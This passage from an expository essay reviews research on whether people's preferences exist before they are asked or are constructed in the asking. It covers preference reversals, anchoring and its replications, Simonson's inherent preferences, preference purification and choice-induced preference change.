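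Braga and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. They found little sign that people moved their bids towards the prices they had seen, which counts against the version of shaping that Isoni and colleagues later supported. They found strong evidence that people cut their bids after a bad result in the market. Someone who buys a gamble and loses tends to bid less next time, even though she knew the odds and they haven't changed. Losing may have taught her how disappointing it is to lose, in which case her lower bid reflects a kind of discovery. But that gives her no clear reason to keep cutting her bid until she is inconsistent in the other direction.

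The market experiments partly support Plott's view. Experience removes some inconsistencies, and List's work suggests that this effect can carry over to new goods, but experience doesn't reliably bring people to one stable ranking. This gives software teams another reason not to assume that users' preferences have settled after a month without requests, since behaviour can look stable for a time and then change.

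### Liking the pillow

Another argument that preferences exist before the encounter concerns how people respond to a thing once they have it, whatever made them choose it. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Itamar Simonson (2008), a marketing professor at Stanford, accepts that context often influences choice. But he thinks his colleagues drew sweeping conclusions from this finding, partly based on experiments with unusual tasks that suited the effect they were meant to demonstrate.

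His explanation is that people find it hard to judge an attribute in absolute terms or to trade one attribute off against another, so they compare the options in front of them. A shopper who can't say how firm a pillow should be can easily see which one is in the middle of the range. She may buy the medium pillow for that reason, though its place in the range has little bearing on whether she will sleep well on it.

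Simonson thinks this is decided by an inherent preference, a relatively stable tendency to be receptive to some things and not to others, which context does not determine. Research Live's *Why do I like pillows?* explains that people are conscious of some of these stable preferences, such as a liking for heavy metal or for facing forwards on a train, but not of others. Simonson holds that inherent preferences have most influence when comparisons are less prominent, especially when people experience the object. On this view, the clinic manager's first request mainly reflected how the analyst had put the question, and her own preferences had more influence after a week with the report. The same account could explain the shift that Thompson and colleagues found. A list makes it easy to compare twenty-one features with seven, but people can't learn from it what the player is like to use.

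Simonson counts receptiveness to things that may not exist yet among existing preferences, which risks confusing what people would accept with what they would come to accept. To avoid this, the claim that use reveals existing preferences has to make predictions in advance. For example, suppose two shoppers have similar necks, and one is nudged into buying a soft pillow and the other a firm one. The claim would predict that they should end up liking the same pillow after sleeping on both. If each came to like the one she had slept on first, the first night would have helped form her preference.

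Simonson's *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* drew replies from researchers who worked on constructed preferences. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) argues that constructed preferences can be stable, because a person who constructs her answer the same way each time will give the same answer without having it stored anywhere. It also argues that context can affect how good an experience is, as well as people's predictions about it, so context still matters when someone uses the pillow at home. It finds the notion of an inherent preference unclear and recommends studying the conditions under which preferences are stable. *The Synthesis of Preference* is more favorable to Simonson's view. It summarizes him as saying that researchers have overstated how much people construct their preferences, that inherent preferences are common and important, and that future work should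 look into where dormant ones come from. It then proposes combining the two views.

The point about experience seems the most damaging. Simonson's argument needs experience to reveal preferences better than choice does, and it often does, because people sleep on a pillow without a row of other pillows beside it. But the manager read her report in a particular week, remembering the one she had before, and after the twelve-field version almost anything would have felt quick. The objection about stability matters less in practice than it seems to. If a person would form the same preference however she arrived at it, an analyst who asked well on the first day would have got the same answer, and it hardly matters to him whether she already held that preference.

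### The rational agent inside

Plott's hypothesis assumes that people have a consistent set of preferences, which they discover through experience. Many economists who study people's mistakes assume the same in order to advise governments on what would make people better off by their own standards. They treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it depends on an odd picture of a human being, in which a perfectly rational agent sits inside a psychological shell. The agent knows exactly what it prefers, but the shell supplies bad information, muddles the calculations and fails to carry out decisions.

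Their main complaint is that nobody has explained how the inner agent does this. Kahneman had already argued against Plott in 1996 that choices which fit the theory of rational choice need a psychological explanation just as much as those that don't. If mental processes produce both, a theorist can't assume that removing the processes behind the inconsistent choices will leave a complete set of consistent ones.

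Infante and colleagues describe a cafeteria where customers tend to choose whatever is at the front of the counter. Joe, a customer, takes the cream cake when it is at the front and the fruit when the fruit is. Infante and colleagues then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control and knows everything in print. If latent preferences are what people would choose with these advantages, SuperReasoner's choice should show what Joe really prefers.

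SuperReasoner knows everything that fruit would do for his health and exactly how much he would enjoy the cake. He would still need a way to turn these facts into a single ranking, and neither economics nor the theory of rational choice supplies one that everybody must accept. Suppose his reasoning leaves the choice open. He shares Joe's feelings, so he is drawn to whichever food is at the front. If he follows that feeling, he breaks no rule of good reasoning, and his choice depends on how the counter is arranged, just as Joe's does. Even if rationality required a complete ranking, he would have to make one up, and it would not be a preference that Joe already had.

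In terms of the manager's report, SuperReasoner has all the right scores, and the dispute is over the weights. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack that they would receive a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. They knew what apples and Mars bars were like, so it is hard to say that they got a fact wrong. The weight they gave to satisfying hunger seems to have changed with the time of day, and neither choice is obviously the one that reflects their true preferences.

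Some economists answer this by stipulating that a consumer's true weights are constant. In a model by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, a rational consumer uses these weights, while a real one gives too much weight to the attributes on which a product differs most from the others on offer. The model can recover the constant weights from enough observations of a consumer's choices. To apply it to the players with 21 and seven features, however, we would first have to assume that the same constant weights lay behind people's judgements before and after use, which is the point in question.

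Infante and colleagues allow that some cases are easy. Energy companies often sell exactly the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers fail to pick the cheapest. These customers would clearly prefer to pay less, because prices can be ranked objectively. The manager's false belief about her reading speed is similar, because a stopwatch could have corrected it. But no comparable measurement exists for how much detail she should give up to save a minute.

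People who decide such a question for themselves may still feel that they have discovered the answer. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described facing a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, which involves two choices. The first is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble that gives a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million. Savage preferred the certain money in the first choice and the bigger prize in the second, which violated his own theory of rational choice.

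He rewrote the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Within each pair, the two options pay the same amount on 89 tickets, so only the other 11 can matter, and on those 11 both pairs offer the same choice. He asked himself whether he would swap a sure $500,000 for a ten in eleven chance of $2.5 million, found that he would not, and changed his mind about the second pair. He wrote that it seemed to him he had "corrected an error". Infante and colleagues reply that he had added one more inclination to the two that conflicted, and trusted it more. He was entitled to do that, but a different train of thought might have led him to give up the other choice. His conviction that he had found a mistake is the same kind of testimony as the manager's "this is the one".

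Professionals can still act for people whose answers conflict. Infante and colleagues discuss a method, from Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker, for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. The doctor fits a psychological model to the answers, resets the parts that represent bias to the values that the standard theory requires, and chooses with the corrected model. Infante and colleagues would not object if the doctor regarded this as regularisation, their term for tidying the data so that a useful model can handle it. A researcher mapping unemployment does the same when she assigns one address to a man with two homes because her map needs one, without supposing that she has discovered where he really lives.

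Hausman commented on the critique by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, who replied in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) has tried to defend purification by separating two notions of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how well a person reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that the idea behind purification needs only structural rationality, which does not require an inner agent.

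This seems right about many ordinary corrections. Suppose the manager says that ease matters twice as much to her as detail, accepts that the long report is a 3 for ease, and still asks for it. Anyone can point out the inconsistency without claiming to know her hidden preferences. But she could resolve it by dropping the long report or by deciding that detail matters more than she had said, and the inconsistency alone doesn't show which she should do.

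## Preferences made at the moment of asking

The inconsistent answers that economists try to purify away are also the main evidence that people often have no ranking until somebody asks for one. The argument has two premises:

1. Equivalent ways of asking a person about the same options sometimes lead her to rank them differently, although she has learned nothing new about them.
2. If she had already ranked the options, every equivalent way of asking would have brought out that ranking.

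So in those cases she had no single ranking beforehand, and she must have formed each ranking as she answered.

The first premise contradicts procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference should give the same ranking. Experiments can test this premise directly, but the second is harder to test because someone might have a ranking and report it badly. The conclusion applies only to cases in which the answers differ.

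### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to make people contradict themselves. They had noticed that people attend mostly to the odds when choosing between bets and mostly to the money when pricing a bet. So each pair had a safe bet, with a high chance of winning a modest sum, and a long shot, with a lower chance of winning a large one. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

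A bet's expected value is the average amount it would pay over a very large number of plays. For these two bets it is almost the same:

- Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone who would rather play the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. On average, they asked 7 cents less than the expected value for safe bets and $3.56 more than the expected value for long shots. Applied to the pair above, those differences give prices of $3.88 for the safe bet and $7.50 for the long shot.

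The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose. Their ratings averaged nearly 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, and were about as high when their prices contradicted their choices as when the two matched. So most of the students don't seem to have been picking at random between two bets they liked equally.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals. They supposed that each student had one true preference and sometimes reported the opposite by mistake, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If *p* is the probability that the true preference is for the safe bet, the answers determine *p* × (1 − *p*), which cannot exceed 0.25. The result was at least 0.27 in all three experiments, so no value of *p* fits. Even with the closest value, one half, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment,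 however, 42.5 percent of the answers combined choosing the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and only 3.1 percent did the reverse.

Another experiment was far more careful and used real gambling. Fourteen men went through the bets three times, with reminders of their earlier answers and encouragement to change them, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for money. Six of them reversed every time they chose a safe bet, and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then interviewed eleven of the men and tried to talk them out of it. If gentle persuasion failed, he described how he could take their money. Suppose a man values the long shot at $7.50 and the safe bet at $3.88. The experimenter sells him the long shot for $7.50, lets him swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buys the safe bet back for $3.88. The experimenter now has both bets again and $3.62 of the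 man's money, and he can start over. Six men changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about this trick. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt.

The effect also appeared outside the university, when Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with patrons of a Las Vegas casino in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973). In one pair, each bet had an expected value of nine chips, worth 25 cents apiece. Of the patrons who chose the safe bet, 87 percent asked a higher price for the long shot.

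Economists did not readily accept this. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott, who proposed the discovered preference hypothesis seventeen years later, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic's 1995 review, which shares its title with his later book, they listed thirteen reasons why the reversals might not matter to economics, including that psychologists had run the experiments and participants might behave oddly around them. They paid people according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and for winnings along the way, and had economists run the sessions. The reversals persisted, as they did when other economists raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of participants.

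A more technical defence holds that choosing and pricing were not equivalent tasks. As Collins and James (2015) note, experimenters usually compare a simple choice with one particular pricing procedure. A participant names her lowest selling price for a bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells at the offer, and otherwise she plays the bet. Under the standard theory of rational choice, she does best by naming her true price. But some economists showed that a person with consistent preferences could still name a misleading price if she violates one of the theory's less central assumptions. This may account for some reversals, but not for those in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, where the students only imagined selling and received no offers.

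Repeated markets are more of a problem for the premise. Grether and Cox (1996) studied the effect with and without markets in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, and Slovic credits them and another team with finally eliminating it. Their markets had repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Later experiments by Loomes and by Braga and their colleagues gave less clear results. Either way, the premise is about how people answer before such training.

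### Why the question changes the answer

A reversal could arise even if people answered every question consistently, provided their preferences were circular. Somebody might prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet. She could have had these preferences for years, although they don't form a ranking. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) found a way to distinguish circular preferences from a failure of procedure invariance. They looked at people who had chosen the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and examined their choices between each bet and a sum of money between the two prices.

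Suppose the person who priced the safe bet at $3.88 and the long shot at $7.50 is offered $5 in place of either bet. If she takes the $5 over the long shot, she had priced the long shot too high. If she prefers the safe bet to the $5, she had priced the safe bet too low. Her preferences are circular only if she prefers the long shot to $5 and $5 to the safe bet. Tversky and his co-authors found that 10 percent of the reversals were circular and the other 90 percent violated procedure invariance. Nearly two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot.

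Their explanation is that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so people who name a price give extra weight to the dollars they could win. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already suggested that people start from the amount to win and adjust it down for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. People hardly need to adjust the $4 they could win on the safe bet, but if they only halve the $16 they could win on the long shot, their price is still far above its expected value. One student said he had set his price at less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was far less than half, he admitted he hadn't been thinking about the odds.

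Slovic's review describes several tests that support this explanation. If reversals happen because prices and prizes are both in dollars, they should be less common when the prizes are dinners or cinema passes, and the rate did fall, from 41 to 24 percent. The effect should also appear without gambling, and it did. When people were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74 percent chose the earlier payment, but 75 percent put a higher cash value on the later one. Researchers also tracked what people looked at on a screen, and found that people who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

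Choosing has its own bias, because people tend to pick the option that is better on the most important attribute, which is easy to do and to justify. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two road safety programmes, one that saved more lives and one that cost less per life saved. Of the people who chose between them, 67 percent took the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

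In a 1995 review, Slovic generalizes from these findings that people construct preferences on the spot, using methods that depend on the task, rather than reading them off a "master list". They might start from a number and adjust it, follow the most prominent attribute, or ignore what the options have in common. The result depends on the wording of the question, the form of the answer and the time available, among other things. Slovic limits this account to options that are "important, complex, and perhaps unfamiliar", such as jobs, homes, cars and surgical treatments.

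### Does pricing only distort the report?

The most serious objection to the argument is that one can accept all of these experiments and still reject the second premise. Perhaps people have a settled ranking of the bets, which their choices express and their prices distort, just as two thermometers can disagree about a patient who has a definite temperature. The results of Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman even seem to show that pricing is the faulty measure, since in most reversals people's choices were consistent with one another and the price of the long shot was out of line. The student who forgot about the odds made a plain mistake, so his price is poor evidence of what he valued. Collins and James explain reversals by a combination of the way people respond and noise in their choices, which leaves room for a definite underlying preference.

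But Tversky and his co-authors warn against treating choice as the true preference. They use "overpricing" to mean only that a price is too high compared with a choice. In the road safety experiment, 67 percent of people chose the programme that saves more lives, but only 4 percent favoured it when they filled in a missing number. At least one method is misleading, and choosing is as likely to be misleading as matching. Agreement between choices is not enough to show that they reveal the real ranking, because the choices could share a bias.

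When thermometers disagree, we have reasons besides their readings to believe that the patient has a temperature. We know from physics what temperature is and why each instrument responds to it, so we can tell which one is broken. With bets, the only evidence of a ranking is what people say and do when somebody asks them. If they have an underlying ranking, people who notice the conflict should tend to give up the same answer, whichever one the experimenter questions, and their first answers should return once a distraction has gone. The 1971 interviews could have tested this, but Lichtenstein and Slovic don't report whether the men changed their choices or their prices, and the experimenter was not neutral, because he pressed harder each time.

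The objection therefore succeeds for some people, including the student who ignored the odds, but not for the two men who insisted on both answers after hearing how this could cost them. One participant explained that his assessment changed when he saw a bet alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something". He does not seem to have misreported a figure. These people could still have a definite ranking, but nothing in the experiments requires one. The second premise is best read as placing the burden of proof on anyone who believes in the ranking, who should be able to say which answers express it and why.

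A middle position is that people have a vague preference, which each method makes precise in its own way. A person might be sure that she prefers the long shot to $1 and $12 to the long shot, but be undecided about any amount in between. The next set of experiments began from something like this idea.

### Arbitrary prices in good order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, two wines and a box of Belgian chocolates. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. One of these answers could lead to a real purchase, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

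The digits carry no information about keyboards, yet students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay about $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. Students with higher numbers offered more for every product. But over 95 percent of students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. The number affected how much students would pay for all the products, but not how they ranked similar ones.

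The students' rankings of the products held, but that is not enough to show that their preferences did, because the price a student would pay also ranks a product against sums of money. A student who would pay $56 for a keyboard prefers it to $30, while a student who would pay only $16 prefers the $30. Whether anyone buys a keyboard depends on preferences of this kind.

Ariely and colleagues explain this by assuming that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose that a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and that her number ends in 25. Because $25 falls inside both ranges, her existing preferences don't determine her answer. She has to answer, so for some reason she says yes to the ordinary wine. She then treats that answer as a precedent. If the ordinary wine is worth $25, the rare one must be worth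 more, so she sets her later prices higher. An economist who saw only the later answers would see a customer who sensibly pays more for better wine, and couldn't tell that she might as easily have started at $10.

People might be unsure what an unfamiliar product is worth, and they can take its price as a hint about quality. To avoid both problems, Ariely and colleagues used unpleasant noises, which have no market price, and let people hear the noise before pricing it. In one experiment, 132 people listened to a 30-second scream over headphones. Some were asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. They then named the lowest payments they would accept for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10. Everybody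 wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds.

The order of the questions also mattered. In a version with noises ten times as long, two groups heard the same sample, then one priced the noises from shortest to longest and the other from longest to shortest. For the 300-second noise in the middle, the group that started with the short noise asked for $5.56 and the group that started with the long one asked for $3.65. People had chosen their first price without much idea of what was reasonable, then moved up or down from it as the noise changed. Their later prices therefore depended on which duration they priced first, an effect called path dependence.

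Ariely and colleagues tested whether people took the suggested sums as information, for instance about how harmful the noise was. They used three different noises, each paired with its own suggested sum. One group saw sums of 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and the other saw them in reverse. Both groups had seen the same sums by the third noise, so the order should not have mattered if they had been gathering information. But the group that began with 90 cents asked for 63 cents, and the group that began with 10 cents asked for 45. The first sum still affected what they asked for, although it came with a different noise.

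An auction did not remove the effect of the starting price either. Students in groups of six to eight bid against each other for the chance to be paid to hear the noise. Bids within each group converged over the rounds, but bids in the groups that started from $1 did not converge with those in the groups that started from 10 cents. The average payment per noise was 59 cents in the $1 groups and 8 cents in the 10-cent groups.

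But the effect seems to be narrow. The number people had started from made no difference when they ranked the noise for annoyance against events such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. It also didn't significantly change whether they would rather hear the noise or have a finger squeezed in a vise. So people could have a fairly settled dislike of the noise without a settled view of how many cents would make up for it. The effect was not limited to money, though. In the last experiment, the starting question changed how many seconds of noise people would endure to avoid drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink.

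### What happened when others tried it

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the manipulation with students in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. WTP and WTA stand for willingness to pay and willingness to accept, the prices people name as buyers and as sellers. The researchers used similar products and replaced the social security number with a computer-generated random number.

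| Average price for a cordless keyboard | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, buying | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling | $38.85 | $47.28 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying | $30.70 | $28.31 |

In the original experiment, the correlation between a student's number and her price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products. Among Fudenberg's sellers it ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 and was statistically significant for only one product, a financial calculator. Still, sellers with the highest numbers asked for somewhat more than those with the lowest on all six products, which would be unlikely if the number had no effect. Among buyers the correlations were all close to zero. Fudenberg and colleagues found no effect when they ran the same test with lotteries.

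They mention that the move from a classroom to a laboratory, or the different goods, might explain the gap, and add that the original result would then not be very robust. Other teams have had mixed results. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List reported in 2014 that they too had found a weaker effect than the original. Simonson, who defends inherent preferences, found with Aimee Drolet in 2004 that an arbitrary number moderately affected what buyers would pay but not what sellers would accept. Random numbers affect factual guesses more reliably, such as guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. When researchers repeated classic experiments of that kind in 36 samples, the effects were larger than in the original studies.

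So the figure of $16 against $56 deserves little weight, and it seems unlikely that people's prices for ordinary goods generally follow whatever number they last saw. But the failures to find an effect of random numbers weaken the construction view less than one might expect, because the argument from procedure invariance never depended on such numbers. Preference reversals come from numbers that belong to the options, such as the $16 prize, and people can use such a number the same way every time. Their prices would then be stable and resist a random suggestion, but would still conflict with their choices. The reversals are best established for lotteries, where Fudenberg and colleagues found no effect of random numbers.

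### Easy comparisons and hard ones

The view that asking creates the preference is weakest where one option is better in every respect. People don't need to construct a preference for 10 seconds of a horrible noise over 60, and they asked for more money to hear longer noises whatever price they had started from. If the clinic's analyst offers the manager the same report with a faster loading time, she will want it however he phrases the question.

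The case that people construct their preferences when asked is also weaker for familiar goods, though it is harder to say why. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people with enough experience of a good may have fairly fixed preferences about it. But a student who remembers that keyboards cost about $50 can answer from that memory, and her answer will be steady even if she has never weighed a keyboard against other things she could buy.

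Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets for expected value and worked out which features would produce the most reversals, so the frequency of reversals in such experiments is weak evidence of how often people's everyday preferences depend on the question. But in 1982 Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel still found a substantial proportion of reversals when the two bets in a pair had different expected values.

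The construction view is strongest when people have to trade off things that have no common measure and that they have rarely compared. Slovic reports an experiment in which people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also put a cash value on each. Forty-one percent chose the air but put the higher value on the computer. Ariely and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them. Neither group probably had a figure in mind before they were asked.

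Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded in 1993 that people who design such surveys should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". They recommended breaking the decision into parts, having people weigh each part openly, and combining the weights, so the answer would at least rest on reasons the person could defend. The clinic manager's decision is more like the lakes case than the noises case, since she must trade detail for time and has probably never compared the two. The analyst could ask her to choose between the two reports, and separately ask how many minutes of her morning each is worth. If her answers conflict, he has little reason to think a more careful interview would uncover the right one, and he would do better to show her the conflict and help her work out a ranking.

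## Whether choosing changes what people prefer, and for how long

If the clinic manager formed her ranking only when the analyst asked for it, the ranking may have lasted only a few hours, or she may have kept it. If she kept it, the analyst's question changed what she prefers, and anyone who asks her next month will find a settled preference that looks as though she had always held it.

Psychologists have studied this since 1956, when Jack Brehm devised the free-choice experiment. People rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they rated about the same, and then rate everything again. In the second round they tend to rate the item they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. Psychologists call the sum of these two changes the spreading of alternatives, or the spread. As Sharot (2010) notes, the idea that choice alters preferences was widely accepted for decades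 after Brehm's experiment.

The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions don't fit together. Suppose the manager likes two layouts for her report about equally, a list and a chart, and picks the list. She has given up the chart's advantages and accepted the list's flaws, and she can ease her discomfort by deciding that the list is better than she had thought and the chart worse. If this is right, choosing can create preferences that people didn't have before.

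### A spread with no change behind it

The free-choice experiment has a flaw that nobody seriously pursued for half a century. Suppose the manager rates the list and the chart 5 out of 10 each, but truly likes the list at 5.5 and the chart at 4.5. Her ratings are slightly off because ratings are always a little rough. When the analyst makes her choose, she takes the list, as she would have all along. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be close to 5.5 and 4.5.

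| | True liking | First rating | Second rating (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List (chosen) | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Chart (rejected) | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |

The list has gained half a point and the chart has lost half a point, which makes a spread of 1 even though her liking for both never changed.

Such errors don't cancel out over many people, because the researchers ask whether the chosen item has gone up, and people tend to choose the item they underrated the first time. The errors would cancel out if the researchers asked whether the whole list had gone up, since some people underrate the list the first time and others overrate it. The effect occurs even if people don't choose perfectly. If they pick the item they truly prefer 80 percent of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

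Chen and Risen turned this into a general argument in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). They assumed that people's rankings and choices both partly reflect their preferences, and that the rankings are imperfect. Suppose each person chooses between two items she ranked two places apart. If preferences are stable, the average gap in the second ranking will still be two places. But people who choose the higher-ranked item probably like it more, relative to the other, than people who choose the lower-ranked one do.

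In an invented example, everyone first ranks one item two places above another. The 75 percent who choose the higher-ranked item now put it three places above its rival, while the 25 percent who choose the lower-ranked item now put it one place above. The originally higher-ranked item still leads by an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2 places, as stable preferences require. Yet the chosen item has gained one place on its rival in the first group and three in the second, so the average spread is 1.5 places even though nobody's preferences have changed.

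Brehm's control group didn't solve the problem. Its members rated the items twice without choosing, so researchers could not tell which item each of them would have picked. To make the groups comparable, researchers looked at whether the item each person first rated higher had moved further ahead, and dropped anyone in the choosing group who had picked the other item, as about a quarter of people do on average. The choosing group therefore lost the people whose ratings were most likely to shift toward the item they first rated lower, but the control group did not.

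Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Each child chose between two stickers she had seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third she had also seemed to like equally. Children took the rejected sticker only 37 percent of the time, which the experimenters compared with the 50 percent they expected if choosing had no effect. But a child who takes sticker A over sticker B probably already liked A more, which leaves three possible orders of preference: ABC, ACB and CAB. Only the first puts B above C. A child whose tastes never changed would therefore take B about a third of the time, so the 37 percent result isn't evidence that rejecting a sticker made the children like it less.

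Alós-Ferrer and Shi later argued in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be recovered. Their criticism affects the claim that the artifact must appear whenever the three assumptions hold. It matters less for the claim that the artifact does appear in ordinary experiments, which has separate support. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated the experiment 10,000 times with true preferences that could not change. The ratings of the chosen and rejected items still moved apart after a hard choice, but hardly at all after an easy one. When both options were attractive, most of the spread came from the rejected item's rating falling, and when both were unattractive, most came from the chosen item's rating rising.

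Dissonance theorists also predict this pattern, because easy choices cause little discomfort. For decades they took the difference between hard and easy choices as confirmation of their theory, but people with fixed tastes and slightly careless ratings would also have produced it.

### What remains after the controls

Chen and Risen addressed this problem by having a second group make the same choice after ranking everything twice, so that any spread between that group's rankings could not be a reaction to the choice. In their first study, 80 students at the University of Chicago ranked fifteen postcard-sized art prints by Monet, Kandinsky and others, and chose between the two they had ranked seventh and ninth. Students who chose after the first ranking showed a spread of 2.20 places. Those who chose after the second showed a spread of 1.75 places, about four-fifths as large, although they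 had not yet chosen when they ranked the prints. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

The students in that study had little to feel uncomfortable about, because they had made a dozen choices and expected to take home only one of the posters they picked. Chen and Risen therefore ran a second study with 100 students, who knew they would get the print they chose and not the one they rejected. This time the spread was 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose last. The difference fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). It suggests that choosing caused about half of the spread, though the study was too small to estimate the proportion precisely.

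Another control is to stop the choice from revealing anything. Sharot and her co-authors asked people to pick between two holiday destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed a nonsense string of letters, so people's picks could not reflect their tastes. They still gave higher ratings than before to the destinations they thought they had picked, but their ratings did not change when a computer picked for them. This comes closer than Brehm's experiment to showing that choosing creates a preference. But the effect was small, and Izuma and Murayama point out that it is significant only on a one-tailed test, which is an easier standard to meet.

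Cohen's *d* measures the size of an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which reflects how much individuals vary. Izuma and Murayama cite an earlier pooled estimate of 0.61 for studies of the usual kind, but found only 0.26 in the four studies that had dealt with the artifact properly. A firmer estimate comes from Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), who pooled 43 studies that avoided the artifact, with 2,191 participants in all, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. They estimate *d* at 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and found no evidence that journals' preference for positive results explains the effect. In a simple comparison of two groups, a *d* of 0.40 means that about 66 percent of the people who chose would show more spread than the average person who did not, compared with 50 percent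 if choosing did nothing.

So choosing does seem to change preferences, by roughly two-thirds as much as the older literature implied, though at least one large study is an exception. *Does choice change preferences?* reports a preregistered online experiment, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan before they had any data. Participants earned money according to their decisions, and one option in each early pair was objectively better. The researchers could therefore randomly decide which options people would end up choosing, without deceiving them, and then check whether people favoured those options in later choices. They found no such effect, at least for gambles.

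This doesn't flatly contradict Enisman and colleagues. A person who takes an obviously better gamble has nothing to weigh up and gives up nothing worth regretting. If preferences change because people work through a difficult trade-off, rather than because they have picked something, an experiment with easy choices would miss the effect. The result does count against the idea that merely choosing something makes people like it more, which is how Brehm's finding is sometimes summarized. But it isn't obvious how much conscious weighing is necessary. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven free-choice experiments with 189 infants too young to talk, and interprets the results as genuine changes of preference.

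### Choice blindness

The clinic manager might also be mistaken about what she chose. In 2005 the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues introduced a method for studying such mistakes. An experimenter shows someone photographs of two faces and asks which is more attractive. He then uses sleight of hand to give her the other photograph as though she had picked it, and asks her to explain her choice. Many people don't notice the swap and give reasons for a choice they never made. The researchers call this choice blindness.

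In a later experiment, Johansson (2013) tested whether people's preferences follow the false choice. The experiment again used pairs of faces, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. They then chose between the same pairs again, and rated the faces for attractiveness at two points. In the second round, participants more often chose faces they had originally rejected but had been led to think they had chosen. They also rated these faces as more attractive at the end of the session, when they saw each face by itself.

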